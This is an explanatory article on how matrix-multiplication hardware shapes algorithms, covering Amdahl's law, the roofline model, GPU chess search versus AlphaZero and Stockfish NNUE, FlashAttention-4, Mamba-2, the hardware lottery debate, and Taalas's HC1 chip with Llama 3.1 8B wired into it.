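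## Which algorithms gain from matrix instructions, and which do not?

An algorithm gains from matrix instructions if it spends most of its time multiplying matrices and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. Amdahl's law quantifies the first condition, and the roofline model quantifies the second. Large neural-network layers usually meet both. Alpha-beta search doesn't meet the first, so programmers who wanted to use matrix hardware for chess had to switch to a different kind of search.

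### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program brings limited gains, because the rest still takes as long as before. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and spends 90 of them on matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's B200, tensor cores are 32 times as fast as the ordinary arithmetic units, so they reduce those 90 seconds to 2.8. The other 10 seconds remain, so the program takes 12.8 seconds and is 7.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast tensor cores couldn't make it more than 10 times as fast.

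The formula assumes that the two parts run one after the other. If a chip can run both at once, the total time is that of the slower part, so kernel programmers put a lot of effort into overlapping different kinds of work.

### The roofline rule

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the roofline rule in their 2009 paper *Roofline*. It uses arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. A program's speed can't exceed the smaller of

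- the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and
- arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth.

The B200 has a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and can move about 8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. A program therefore needs at least 281 operations per byte (2,250 / 8) to reach the peak.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has 34 megabytes of 16-bit weights. To process one word, the chip reads all the weights and does 34 million operations, or one per byte. At that ratio, memory bandwidth limits the chip to at most 8 trillion operations a second, 0.4 percent of its peak. To process 1,024 words at once, it does 34 billion operations and moves about 50 megabytes, including the inputs and outputs. It then does 680 operations per byte, enough to keep the tensor cores busy.

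The same layer can therefore use a tensor core very well or very badly, depending on how many words it processes each time its weights are read. This is why companies that run language models for many users combine requests from different users.

### Why alpha-beta gains so little

A classical chess program mostly compares numbers, looks up values in tables and branches on the results. It has almost no matrices to multiply, so *p* is close to zero and tensor cores can't help. The GPU's thousands of ordinary arithmetic units might help if the search could keep them busy.

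A game-tree search can examine all positions at a given depth at once instead of waiting for cut-offs, but it then has to examine far more positions. At six plies, a search without cut-offs has 1.84 billion leaves, about 21,000 times as many as the 85,749 that alpha-beta needs with perfect move ordering. A B200 has 18,944 ordinary 32-bit units, so even if all of them were always busy, the whole chip would take slightly longer than a single unit running perfectly ordered alpha-beta. At 12 plies, the search without cut-offs has more than 900 million times as many leaves as perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

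A GPU program therefore has to prune, and each cut-off depends on a result from an earlier move. Parallel chess programs can search the first move by itself to get a good test value, then share the remaining moves among the processors. This works for a few dozen processors, but a GPU needs thousands of independent tasks.

The threads in a warp also delay one another. Suppose each of the 32 threads searches a different position with 35 legal moves. In 31 of the positions the first move causes a cut-off, but the last thread has to try all 35. The warp needs 35 rounds, and only 66 of the 1,120 thread-rounds (6 percent) do useful work.

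Memory bandwidth is less of a problem for alpha-beta. If a program carries out 1,000 instructions per position and reads one 64-byte block from its transposition table, it does about 16 operations per byte. The B200's ordinary units need about 9 operations per byte to reach their peak. Alpha-beta could pass this roofline test and still run slowly, because the test is accurate only if the program always has independent work ready.

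### Attempts to run it on a GPU

*A Parallel Algorithm for Game Tree Search Using GPGPU* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015) measures how much of the GPU's advantage remains with pruning. It compares the paper's GPU search with conventional CPU search in chess and Connect6, in which players try to get six stones in a row.

| Game | GPU speed-up without pruning | GPU speed-up with pruning |
|---|---|---|
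| Connect6 | 89.95 | 10.58 |
| Chess | 11.43 | 7.26 |

Pruning removed nearly nine tenths of the speed-up in Connect6 and over a third in chess. The remaining 7.26-fold speed-up in chess is still useful, but if each extra ply takes six times the work, it deepens the search by only 1.1 plies. If the comparison used only one CPU core, a CPU with many cores could match much of that speed-up.

In *Parallel Alpha-Beta Algorithm on the GPU*, Strnad and Guid (2011) ran alpha-beta on reversi boards of different sizes. Small boards didn't provide enough parallel work to use the GPU efficiently, but larger ones brought substantial speed-ups.

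Playing thousands of games at once also gives a GPU more work. According to slides from NVIDIA (2010), a GPU was 5 to 6 times as fast as a CPU at reversi, Connect Four and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe when it played 16,000 or 32,000 games simultaneously. This would help someone who needs a large collection of games, but not a player waiting for one move.

Diverging threads can also limit random sampling on a GPU. *Development and Application of a Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm* (2024) tested a search that plays out many random continuations of the board game Da Vinci Code. The CPU version sped up in proportion to the number of threads, but the GPU version didn't, because its threads took different branches and competed for memory.

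### AlphaZero changes the search

The Chessprogramming wiki distinguishes running the search on a GPU, as the program Zeta does, from using the GPU only to run a neural network that evaluates positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which follows the same approach, use specialised hardware only for the neural network.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and a probability for each move. The search builds a tree by walking down from the current position many times. At each step, it chooses the move with the highest value of

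Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the network assigned to it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P and few visits.

Suppose c is 1 and the position has had 36 visits. Move A has an average result of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 and 30 visits, so it scores 0.54. Move B has an average result of 0.4, a probability of 0.3 and 5 visits, so it scores 0.70, and the search follows it. When the search reaches a new position, it sends that position to the network and uses the network's evaluation to update the averages of the moves that led there.

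This search can collect many positions before it needs the network's outputs. While B's new position is waiting, the program can temporarily record the visit as a loss. B's score then drops to 0.43, so the next walk takes A, and the program can send both positions to the network together. However, the second walk has to start without the result of the first.

Batches matter because of the roofline rule. A typical layer in AlphaZero's network has about 590,000 weights and uses each one on all 64 squares, which makes 128 operations per byte with 8-bit weights. Google's first TPU could do 92 trillion operations a second but read only 34 billion bytes of weights in that time. To reach its peak speed, it needed 2,700 operations per byte, so it had to process at least 21 positions together.

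*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero. It searched 60,000 positions a second on four of these TPUs, while the version of Stockfish it played searched 60 million on 44 CPU cores. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero searched a thousand times fewer positions but did far more arithmetic on each. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 1.45 billion multiply-accumulates per evaluation. Counting each as two operations, 60,000 evaluations a second require about 174 trillion operations a second, nearly half the combined peak of the four TPUs.

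### Stockfish puts a small network on the CPU

Stockfish's developers took nearly the opposite approach in 2020, keeping alpha-beta search on the CPU and replacing most of the hand-written evaluation with a neural network small enough to run there. Yu Nasu had invented the network's design, called NNUE, for shogi programs two years earlier.

Most of the network's weights are in its first layer, which has an input for each combination of a piece, its square and a king's square. In the 2020 version, the program kept 256 running totals for each side's view of the board, or 512 in all. Each input that applied to a side's view added one weight to each of that side's totals.

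Only a few inputs change when a player moves. If a pawn on c4 takes a queen on d5, the program subtracts the weights for the old pawn and the queen and adds those for a pawn on d5. That takes 1,536 additions and subtractions, compared with about 15,000 to add up a full board. The Deep Blue chip updated its total of piece values in the same way, but it had one total instead of 512. When a king moves, the program has to calculate that side's totals from scratch.

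The remaining layers need about 17,400 multiply-accumulates. A CPU's vector instructions can process 16 or 32 of these short numbers at a time, so the whole evaluation takes roughly a thousand instructions. AlphaZero's network does about 76,000 times as much arithmetic per position.

A GPU could do the arithmetic for NNUE much faster than a CPU, but sending it a single position and getting the score back would take several microseconds. A CPU core can search several positions in that time. In alpha-beta search, the choice of the next position often depends on the score of the current one, so the search can't fill a batch in the meantime.

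The small network improved play enough to justify slowing down the search. In its developers' tests against Stockfish 11, Stockfish 12, the first version with NNUE, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Later networks are larger, but according to its release notes, Stockfish 18 can still search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, about four times Deep Blue's average.

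### Which approach plays better?

Leela was briefly stronger than Stockfish. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) describes a 200-game final played a few months before Stockfish adopted NNUE.

Since then, Stockfish has won every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that it scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in the season 28 final, a lead of about 50 rating points. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 in the six finals from season 23 to season 28, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

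Leela didn't reach the final in season 29, and Reckless took its place. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with a small network that runs on a CPU. Stockfish won the final 59–41 in April 2026, its twelfth title in a row according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish's developers have since released version 19, which they rate up to 44 points above version 18.

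These matches compare each program together with its hardware. Leela runs on GPUs and Stockfish on a large CPU server, and nobody can say exactly how many CPU cores equal one GPU. The results still show that a method with almost no use for tensor cores can beat one built around them. Some of Stockfish's strength also comes from Leela, because Stockfish's developers train its networks partly on positions that Leela has evaluated.

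### Exponentials hold up attention

Amdahl's law also applies inside language models. An attention layer multiplies two matrices to get a score for each pair of words, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and multiplies the weights by a third matrix. Softmax raises a fixed number to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the fixed number is 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 1, which gives the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

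A separate unit computes these powers. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia doubled the speed of the tensor cores from Hopper to Blackwell but didn't speed up this unit. Each streaming multiprocessor on a B200 can do 8,192 16-bit matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials.

For a tile of *M* × *N* scores, where each word has *d* numbers, the two matrix products take 4*MNd*/8,192 cycles and the exponentials take *MN*/16. If *M*, *N* and *d* are all 128, both take 1,024 cycles. The same formulas give the other rows of this table:

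| Hardware | Cycles for matrix products | Cycles for exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Blackwell B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B200 with matrix products four times as fast | 256 | 1,024 |
| Blackwell B200 with twice as many exponentials per cycle | 1,024 | 512 |

If the steps ran one after the other, going from Hopper to the B200 would reduce the total from 3,072 cycles to 2,048, so doubling the matrix speed would make attention only 1.5 times as fast. If the steps overlapped perfectly, attention would be twice as fast. Making the matrix products another four times as fast would then not help further, because the exponentials would still take 1,024 cycles. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* encountered this limit with 4-bit numbers, though its measurements also showed that competition for tensor memory restricted the overlap.

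Zadouri and colleagues used several methods to ease the bottleneck at the exponential unit. Their kernel works on two tiles at once, so one can use the tensor cores while the other goes through softmax. It also computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. To find 2^−2.3, for example, it splits the power into 2^−3 × 2^0.7. A short polynomial approximates 2^0.7, and multiplying the floating-point result by 2^−3 only changes its exponent bits.

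The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the hardware unit's. This hardly matters here, because rounding the result to 16 bits introduces an error more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's.

To avoid very large numbers, softmax kernels usually subtract the highest score seen so far before computing exponentials. If a later tile contains a higher score, they have to rescale the earlier results. FlashAttention-4 also saves work by rescaling only when the new maximum would change the scale by more than a factor of 256, and it corrects for the difference at the end.

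The finished kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second on a B200, 71 percent of the peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library and 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a further gain of 7.3 percent on average, partly from subtracting a fixed number so that the kernel seldom needs to rescale. One variant, for models that use only earlier words, became 1.5 percent slower on the forward pass.

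Training has a different bottleneck, which is access to shared memory. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that the backward pass, which determines how to adjust the weights, needs 2,560 cycles for matrix products but 3,328 for reading and writing shared memory. Letting two multiprocessors share their inputs reduces the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

Nvidia has also changed the chip. Its newer B300 can do 32 exponentials per cycle, twice as many as the B200.

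### Mamba-2 turns a recurrence into a matrix

Other networks had almost no matrix products to begin with. A state-space model reads a text in order and keeps a summary, called the state, which it updates at every word. In its simplest form,

state = a × previous state + input

where *a* controls how quickly the model forgets. With *a* = 0.5 and the inputs 4, 2 and 6, the state goes 4, 4, 8. Each value depends on the one before, which looks like a poor fit for a GPU.

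Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, used a method called a parallel scan to avoid doing all the steps in sequence, but the scan ran on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Tri Dao and Albert Gu replaced it in Mamba-2, which they described in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024). They used the fact that one matrix product can give all the states at once:

| Weight of input 1 (4) | Weight of input 2 (2) | Weight of input 3 (6) | State |
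|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

The size of this matrix would grow with the square of the number of words, so Mamba-2 divides a long text into chunks. It uses matrix products within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next.

The new method does more arithmetic than a step-by-step calculation but does most of it on tensor cores. Nvidia's Ampere-generation A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second but only 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones. Dao and Gu report that their layer was 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan, which made much larger states practical.

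Dao and Gu had to restrict the model to get this speed. Mamba could forget different parts of its state at different rates, while Mamba-2 uses a single rate for each large group of parts. They judged that the larger state mattered more than the lost flexibility, and their language models performed about as well as comparable transformers.

### GPU circuits for other algorithms

Chip designers can also add hardware for an algorithm that doesn't suit matrix instructions. Nvidia's Hopper chips have instructions for dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. In the Smith-Waterman algorithm, each entry is the largest of zero and three sums based on neighbouring entries. One of Hopper's instructions can combine an addition with a comparison, so the program needs fewer instructions per entry. Nvidia claims that dynamic programming runs up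 to seven times faster with these instructions than on its Ampere chips.

Ray tracing is more like game search. To draw a realistic picture, a graphics program follows rays of light to find the first object each one hits. It groups the objects into boxes inside larger boxes, and if a ray misses a box, the program skips everything inside. This is a tree search with pruning. Rays in the same warp soon take different branches.

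Nvidia added circuits for ray tracing in 2018, in the Turing generation. They test rays against boxes and triangles and search the tree of boxes without using the GPU's ordinary instructions for every step. Nvidia said that a Turing card could trace more than 10 billion rays a second, compared with 1.1 billion on the previous card.

The decisions in ray tracing are as irregular as those in chess, but one ray's result doesn't affect which boxes another ray can skip, so a picture provides millions of independent searches. A chess program searches one tree, and results in one branch keep changing the bounds for others. Ray tracing also had a much larger market than chess.

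### The hardware lottery

If chips favour some algorithms this strongly, they could also influence which ideas researchers take seriously. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her argument has five steps:

1. Many conditions have to be right for a research idea to succeed, and one of them is that existing machines can run it well.
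2. Researchers usually have to take the hardware as given, because a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.
3. Unsuitable hardware has delayed good ideas in the past, sometimes for decades.
4. Chip makers now specialise in the operations that commercial neural networks use, above all matrix multiplication.
5. Ideas that need other operations therefore face a growing disadvantage, and a better approach than today's could be among them.

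Neural networks are Hooker's main historical example. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, by the 1960s and combined it with modern image-recognition networks in 1989. Most of the field took these networks seriously only after researchers ran them on GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. Hooker mentions a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

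The example shows that hardware mattered a great deal, but the large collections of labelled pictures that made the results of 2012 possible didn't exist in 1989 either. It's hard to say how much earlier neural networks would have succeeded if someone had built a GPU in the 1980s.

Nvidia's specifications support Hooker's claim that the disadvantage is growing. In 2017, the tensor cores on a V100 were 8 times as fast as its ordinary units. The ratio was 16 on the A100 in 2020 and is 32 on the B200. An algorithm that can't use tensor cores runs over four times as fast on a B200 as on a V100, but algorithms that use them run about 18 times as fast.

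Hooker's evidence that this harms particular ideas is weaker. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that keeps track of how the parts of an object fit together. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. The chips therefore made the idea slow to test, but this doesn't show that it would have succeeded on better hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to study.

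### Do ideas and chips adapt to each other?

One reply to Hooker is that algorithms and hardware can each be changed to suit the other. Researchers reshaped an idea to suit the chip in Mamba-2, and Nvidia changed the chip to suit the algorithms when it gave the B300 a faster exponential unit. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, calls this co-design and adds that the hardware lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that already run well.

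But he doesn't think co-design has removed the problem. Chips take two or three years to develop, while machine-learning methods can change within weeks or months. He worries that hardware built for transformers could crowd out alternatives such as text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole text instead of adding one word at a time. He suggests, among other things, chips that combine fixed circuits for common operations with a more flexible part for new ones.

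Chip changes so far have mostly helped ideas that were already popular. Nvidia had a good reason to double the exponential rate because nearly every large language model uses softmax, while no capsule network ever had that many users. Hooker expected this pattern because, according to a talk she cites, new hardware is worthwhile only if its use lasts more than three years.

In 2020, she also expected the next few generations of chips to support two ways of compressing a network that GPUs handled badly: storing different weights with different precision, and deleting unimportant weights wherever they occur. Chips have since supported the part of each idea that fits a matrix instruction. Blackwell's 4-bit formats, which have a scale for each small block, go some way towards the first. For the second, Nvidia's tensor cores can skip zeros only in a regular pattern, such as two in every group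 of four.

### Does more computation win on merit?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues instead that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. On this view, neural networks won on their merits, and GPUs determined only when they won.

Chess, one of his examples, only partly supports his argument. Deep Blue won with a huge search, but it also relied on a great deal of human chess knowledge. The later history fits better, since a learned network made Stockfish stronger when it replaced evaluation rules that people had refined for years.

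Sutton's argument does not establish which methods can use the computation that becomes available. A B200 can do far more computation for a method built on matrix products than for one that needs ordinary arithmetic. Even if two methods benefited equally from each extra operation, the one built on matrix products would do better on a B200 because it could use more operations.

In machine translation, Google overtook its rivals in 2005 with a statistical system that learned from over a trillion words, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023). Scale mattered most within that approach, and each further step in quality required twice as much data. Neural networks replaced statistical systems after a decade of steady improvement. Saphra and colleagues attribute the change partly to new hardware, and they recommend that researchers keep exploring methods that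 might scale well on future chips.

Chess is also the best available test of the two explanations, because each kind of program can use hardware that suits it and the results are easy to compare. Matrix hardware made Leela possible, but alpha-beta programs became competitive again once someone found a network that suited a CPU. Stockfish's developers could add such a network cheaply because they could test every change on volunteers' ordinary computers.

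A researcher with an alternative to the transformer has a harder task. Small experiments can compare the two methods by the number of operations they need instead of by running time, which removes much of the chip's influence. But they can't show whether the alternative would keep its advantage in a model thousands of times larger, and training that larger model on a chip that doesn't suit it could cost many times as much as training the transformer.

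## What happens when a whole neural network is wired into a chip?

A chip with a network's weights in its wiring can generate text for a single user far faster than a GPU, because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. But it can run only that network. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, demonstrated such a chip, running a small language model, in February 2026, and AMD bought the company later that year. Whether such a chip is worth making depends mostly on how many people use the model and for how long.

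### Why a single user waits for memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip runs the whole network to choose each token, and it can't start on the next one until it has finished the current one. In most small models, each token requires every weight.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, has eight billion weights, which take up 16 billion bytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read about 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it can read all the weights at most 300 times a second. By the roofline rule for a batch of one, this limits a single user to 300 tokens a second, however fast the GPU's tensor cores are. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives Nvidia's own figure for this model as about 230 tokens a second, roughly three quarters of the limit.

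Serving many users together makes much better use of the chip, because the chip reads each weight once for all of them. But each user has a separate key-value (KV) cache, which holds the attention layers' results for earlier tokens, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token at 16 bits, or about 200 megabytes for a text of 1,500 tokens.

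With 100 such users, the H200 has to read 16 gigabytes of weights and 20 gigabytes of cache to give each user one more token. It could do this at most 135 times a second, which makes about 13,500 tokens a second in total but only 135 per user.

Several methods can raise the limit without a new kind of chip. Four-bit weights take up a quarter of the space, which raises the limit to 1,200 tokens a second. A small model can also predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass through its weights.

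Another way is to divide the model among many chips, so that each reads only a part. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the example of Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running finished models. A group of 128 Jalapeño chips could read a model with a trillion 4-bit weights more than 2,000 times a second. Actual speeds are far lower, partly because the chips have to exchange results as they work through the layers.

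### Keeping the weights in fast memory

The mildest form of specialisation is to keep the weights in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. SRAM sits on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits, and users can load a different model into it at any time. But SRAM normally needs six transistors per bit. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of it, so holding Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight takes about 70 chips.

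Cerebras, another California company, makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Its current design has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, enough for the whole model. The table compares speeds for one user, and its ranges combine the figures from heise online and *From LLM to Silicon* (2026).

| System | Where the weights are | Tokens a second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Memory beside the chip | 230 | Nvidia |
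| Nvidia B200 | Memory beside the chip | 353 | Taalas |
| Groq | SRAM on many chips | 594–609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | SRAM on one wafer | 1,936–1,981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | Wiring of one chip | about 17,000 | Taalas |

Memory speed doesn't explain the result for Cerebras. The company advertises a memory speed of 21 quadrillion bytes a second, enough to read the weights 1.3 million times, yet the system produces only about 2,000 tokens in that time. Most of the time must go into other steps, such as moving results from one layer to the next, so HC1's lead over Cerebras can't come only from faster access to the weights.

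SRAM's main drawback is the space it needs. According to another article in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) coverage, memory and logic already fill Cerebras's whole wafer, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other. Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips on top of the wafer, but not until two generations from now.

### Circuits for one kind of model

A chip could also have circuits for one network design while leaving the weights changeable. In 2024, Etched, a company in San Jose, announced a chip that would run only transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models.

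The product seems to have become more flexible since then. According to SVDaily's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With $800 Million Funding* (2026), Etched has a working chip that runs DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, which began as an alternative to the transformer. The company reports more than $1 billion in signed contracts and says it is testing its first full system with customers. The announcement gives no speeds, so it doesn't show how much this kind of specialisation gains over a GPU.

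### How HC1 stores a model

HC1 stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in read-only memory (ROM), whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. A factory builds a chip in layers and sets each layer's pattern with a mask, a kind of stencil for light. In mask ROM, what a transistor stores depends on whether one of these patterns includes a connection for it.

This takes much less space than SRAM. Even at three bits each, eight billion weights would need 144 billion SRAM transistors, while all of HC1 has 53 billion. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. Taiwan's TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process.

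Taalas hasn't explained exactly how the ROM and the multipliers work together. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that one transistor both stores four bits and does the multiplication. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which describes an open-source tool for designing similar chips, interprets Taalas's patent filing differently. In that interpretation, each cell has one transistor that can connect to different output wires, but separate logic does the multiplication after the circuit reads the stored bits.

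The academic paper *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes replacing most multipliers with wiring that sends each input to a region of the chip corresponding to its weight. Suppose a neuron has the inputs 5, 2, 4 and 3 and the weights 3, −1, 3 and −1. The region for 3 receives 5 and 4, which add up to 9. The region for −1 receives 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The output is 3 × 9 − 5 = 22. The circuit needs one multiplication for each different weight instead of one for each input.

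In GPT-OSS 120B, the open OpenAI model that the paper uses, a neuron can have 2,880 inputs. Four-bit weights have at most 16 different values, so 16 multiplications by fixed numbers would be enough if inputs with the same weight were added first. The weights are recorded only in the wires that lead to the regions. The design puts these wires in the upper metal layers and leaves the transistors underneath the same for every model.

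HC1 still needs some SRAM, because the KV cache changes with every token. This could be a serious limit for long texts. At 16 bits, the cache for 2,000 tokens would take about 13 billion transistors, a quarter of the chip's total. For 10,000 tokens it would take 63 billion, more than HC1 has. Storing the cache in fewer bits would reduce these numbers, but longer conversations would still need more writable memory.

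### How fast is it in a fair comparison?

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user, at a tenth of the power consumption and a twentieth of the build cost of existing systems. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 0.06 seconds, compared with more than four seconds on an H200.

Outside evidence supports Taalas's speed claim but not its other claims. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison also tried it and joked in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) that it was so fast a video of the demo would look like a screenshot. Neither could measure the chip's power use or cost through a website.

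At two operations per weight for each token, HC1's 17,000 tokens a second take about 272 trillion operations a second, only 12 percent of a B200's 16-bit peak. The GPU has enough multipliers to match that speed, but it can't move the weights to them fast enough.

Part of HC1's 74-fold lead over the H200 comes from using fewer bits per weight. If the H200 also used 4-bit weights, it could generate at most 1,200 tokens a second, one-fourteenth of HC1's speed. This 14-fold gap is probably a better measure of the gain from fixing the weights in the chip, though a real H200 wouldn't reach that limit.

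HC1's energy advantage over a GPU depends heavily on how many people use the GPU at once. *From LLM to Silicon* lists 700 watts for an H200, which works out to about 3 joules per token for a single user. HC1 uses about 0.015 joules per token if it draws 250 watts, its share of a ten-card server's power. With 100 users, the H200 can generate at most 13,500 tokens a second, which lowers its energy use to about 0.05 joules per token, or 3.5 times HC1's. Taalas could widen this gap if HC1 can process several users' tokens at once, each at a different layer.

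The same paper estimates that reading a bit takes 20 picojoules from off-chip memory and 0.5 from on-chip ROM. The off-chip figure looks too high for a modern GPU, because the H200's memory alone would then draw 770 watts at full speed. The paper also says that memory uses about 150 watts per GPU, which works out to 4 picojoules per bit. At that rate, ROM would be 8 times as efficient per bit instead of 40.

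### What three-bit weights cost in quality

A 3-bit weight can have only eight values. HC1 uses 3 bits for some weights and 6 for others. Bajic acknowledges that the model's answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU, but he doesn't say by how much.

*Exstill* (2026) estimates that HC1's eight-billion-weight model answers about as well as an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights. The paper proposes a rival chip, so its estimate needs an independent check. If the estimate is right, HC1 should be compared with a GPU running a 1.7-billion-weight model. At 16 bits per weight, that model takes up 3.4 gigabytes, and an H200 could produce at most 1,400 tokens a second for one user. HC1 would still be 12 times as fast, but a buyer who needed only that quality could use a much cheaper model than one with eight billion weights.

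Bajic says the loss comes from a number format that Taalas chose before the industry had settled on standard short formats. Taalas's second-generation design, HC2, will use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers, though these also reduced accuracy somewhat in tests on GPUs.

### What the owner can still change

HC1's owner can set how much text the model takes into account, up to the limit of the SRAM. The chip also supports low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way of adjusting a network without changing its original weights.

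An adapter adds a small correction to a layer's outputs. The two-neuron layer from the matrix example turns the inputs 2, 1 and 3 into 8 and −3. A simple adapter might first combine the inputs into one number, 3, by adding the first two. It would then add half of that number to the first output and subtract the same amount from the second, making them 9.5 and −4.5.

A real adapter combines the inputs into several such numbers, often 8 or 16. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, an adapter that uses 16 numbers has 131,072 weights, while the layer itself has 16.8 million. The SRAM can therefore hold adapters for all the layers, although it is too small for the model's own eight billion weights.

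An adapter may be enough to teach a model a company's writing style or a fixed format for its answers. It can't add layers, and because it has so few weights, it can't turn Llama 3.1 8B into a much more capable model. A fault that an adapter can't correct will remain until the owner replaces the chip, which matters for oversight as well as cost.

### Two months for a new model

Taalas puts a new model on the chip by changing two metal layers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip has more than 100 layers, so nearly all of the design stays the same. Taalas says it can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in about two months.

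Two months would be extremely fast for a chip. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says that chip design usually takes 18 months to two years and that Jalapeño took nine months. Those times are for new designs, though, while Taalas's two months begin after it has designed the rest of the chip. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when HC1, Taalas's first product, appeared, so HC1 doesn't show that the company can meet the two-month schedule.

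Two months is still slow by the standards of AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI put the median time a leading model stays in front at about seven weeks in 2026. Even if Taalas received the best model on the day of its release, another would typically have overtaken it before the cards were ready.

Not every customer needs the best model, however. The Next Platform argues that people become attached to the models they use, citing the complaints when OpenAI moved its customers to GPT-5. A company may also prefer to keep a model it has tested thoroughly. For these customers, a chip with a built-in model stays useful for as long as they would have kept the model anyway.

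### Large models need many different chips

HC1 has room for eight billion weights, and Taalas expects HC2 to hold about 20 billion. DeepSeek R1, an open model from 2025, has 671 billion, so it would need 34 HC2 chips. A model with a trillion weights would need 50.

Each of these chips would contain a different part of the model. If each needed its own two masks, the 34 chips for DeepSeek R1 would need 68 masks. A GPU owner can use identical chips for all parts of a model and give them different work the next day.

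DeepSeek R1 is also less suited to fixed wiring than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses a few groups of weights for each token and therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. A GPU can skip reading the others, so its speed limit for one user is much higher than the model's full size would imply. A hardwired system needs space for all the weights, although the unused ones should consume little energy.

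Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on its first-generation design in spring 2026 and a frontier model on HC2 by winter. In November, *Exstill* still used HC1 for its comparison with Taalas. A reasoning model would be a good test of the technology because it writes many tokens before it answers. A faster chip would save users a lot of waiting, but the tokens would also fill the KV cache quickly.

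### AMD and Nvidia buy in

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. The Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) says AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The price is about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, but AMD will pay up to $1.4 billion of that only if Taalas meets certain conditions. The Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* says AMD hasn't announced which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale.

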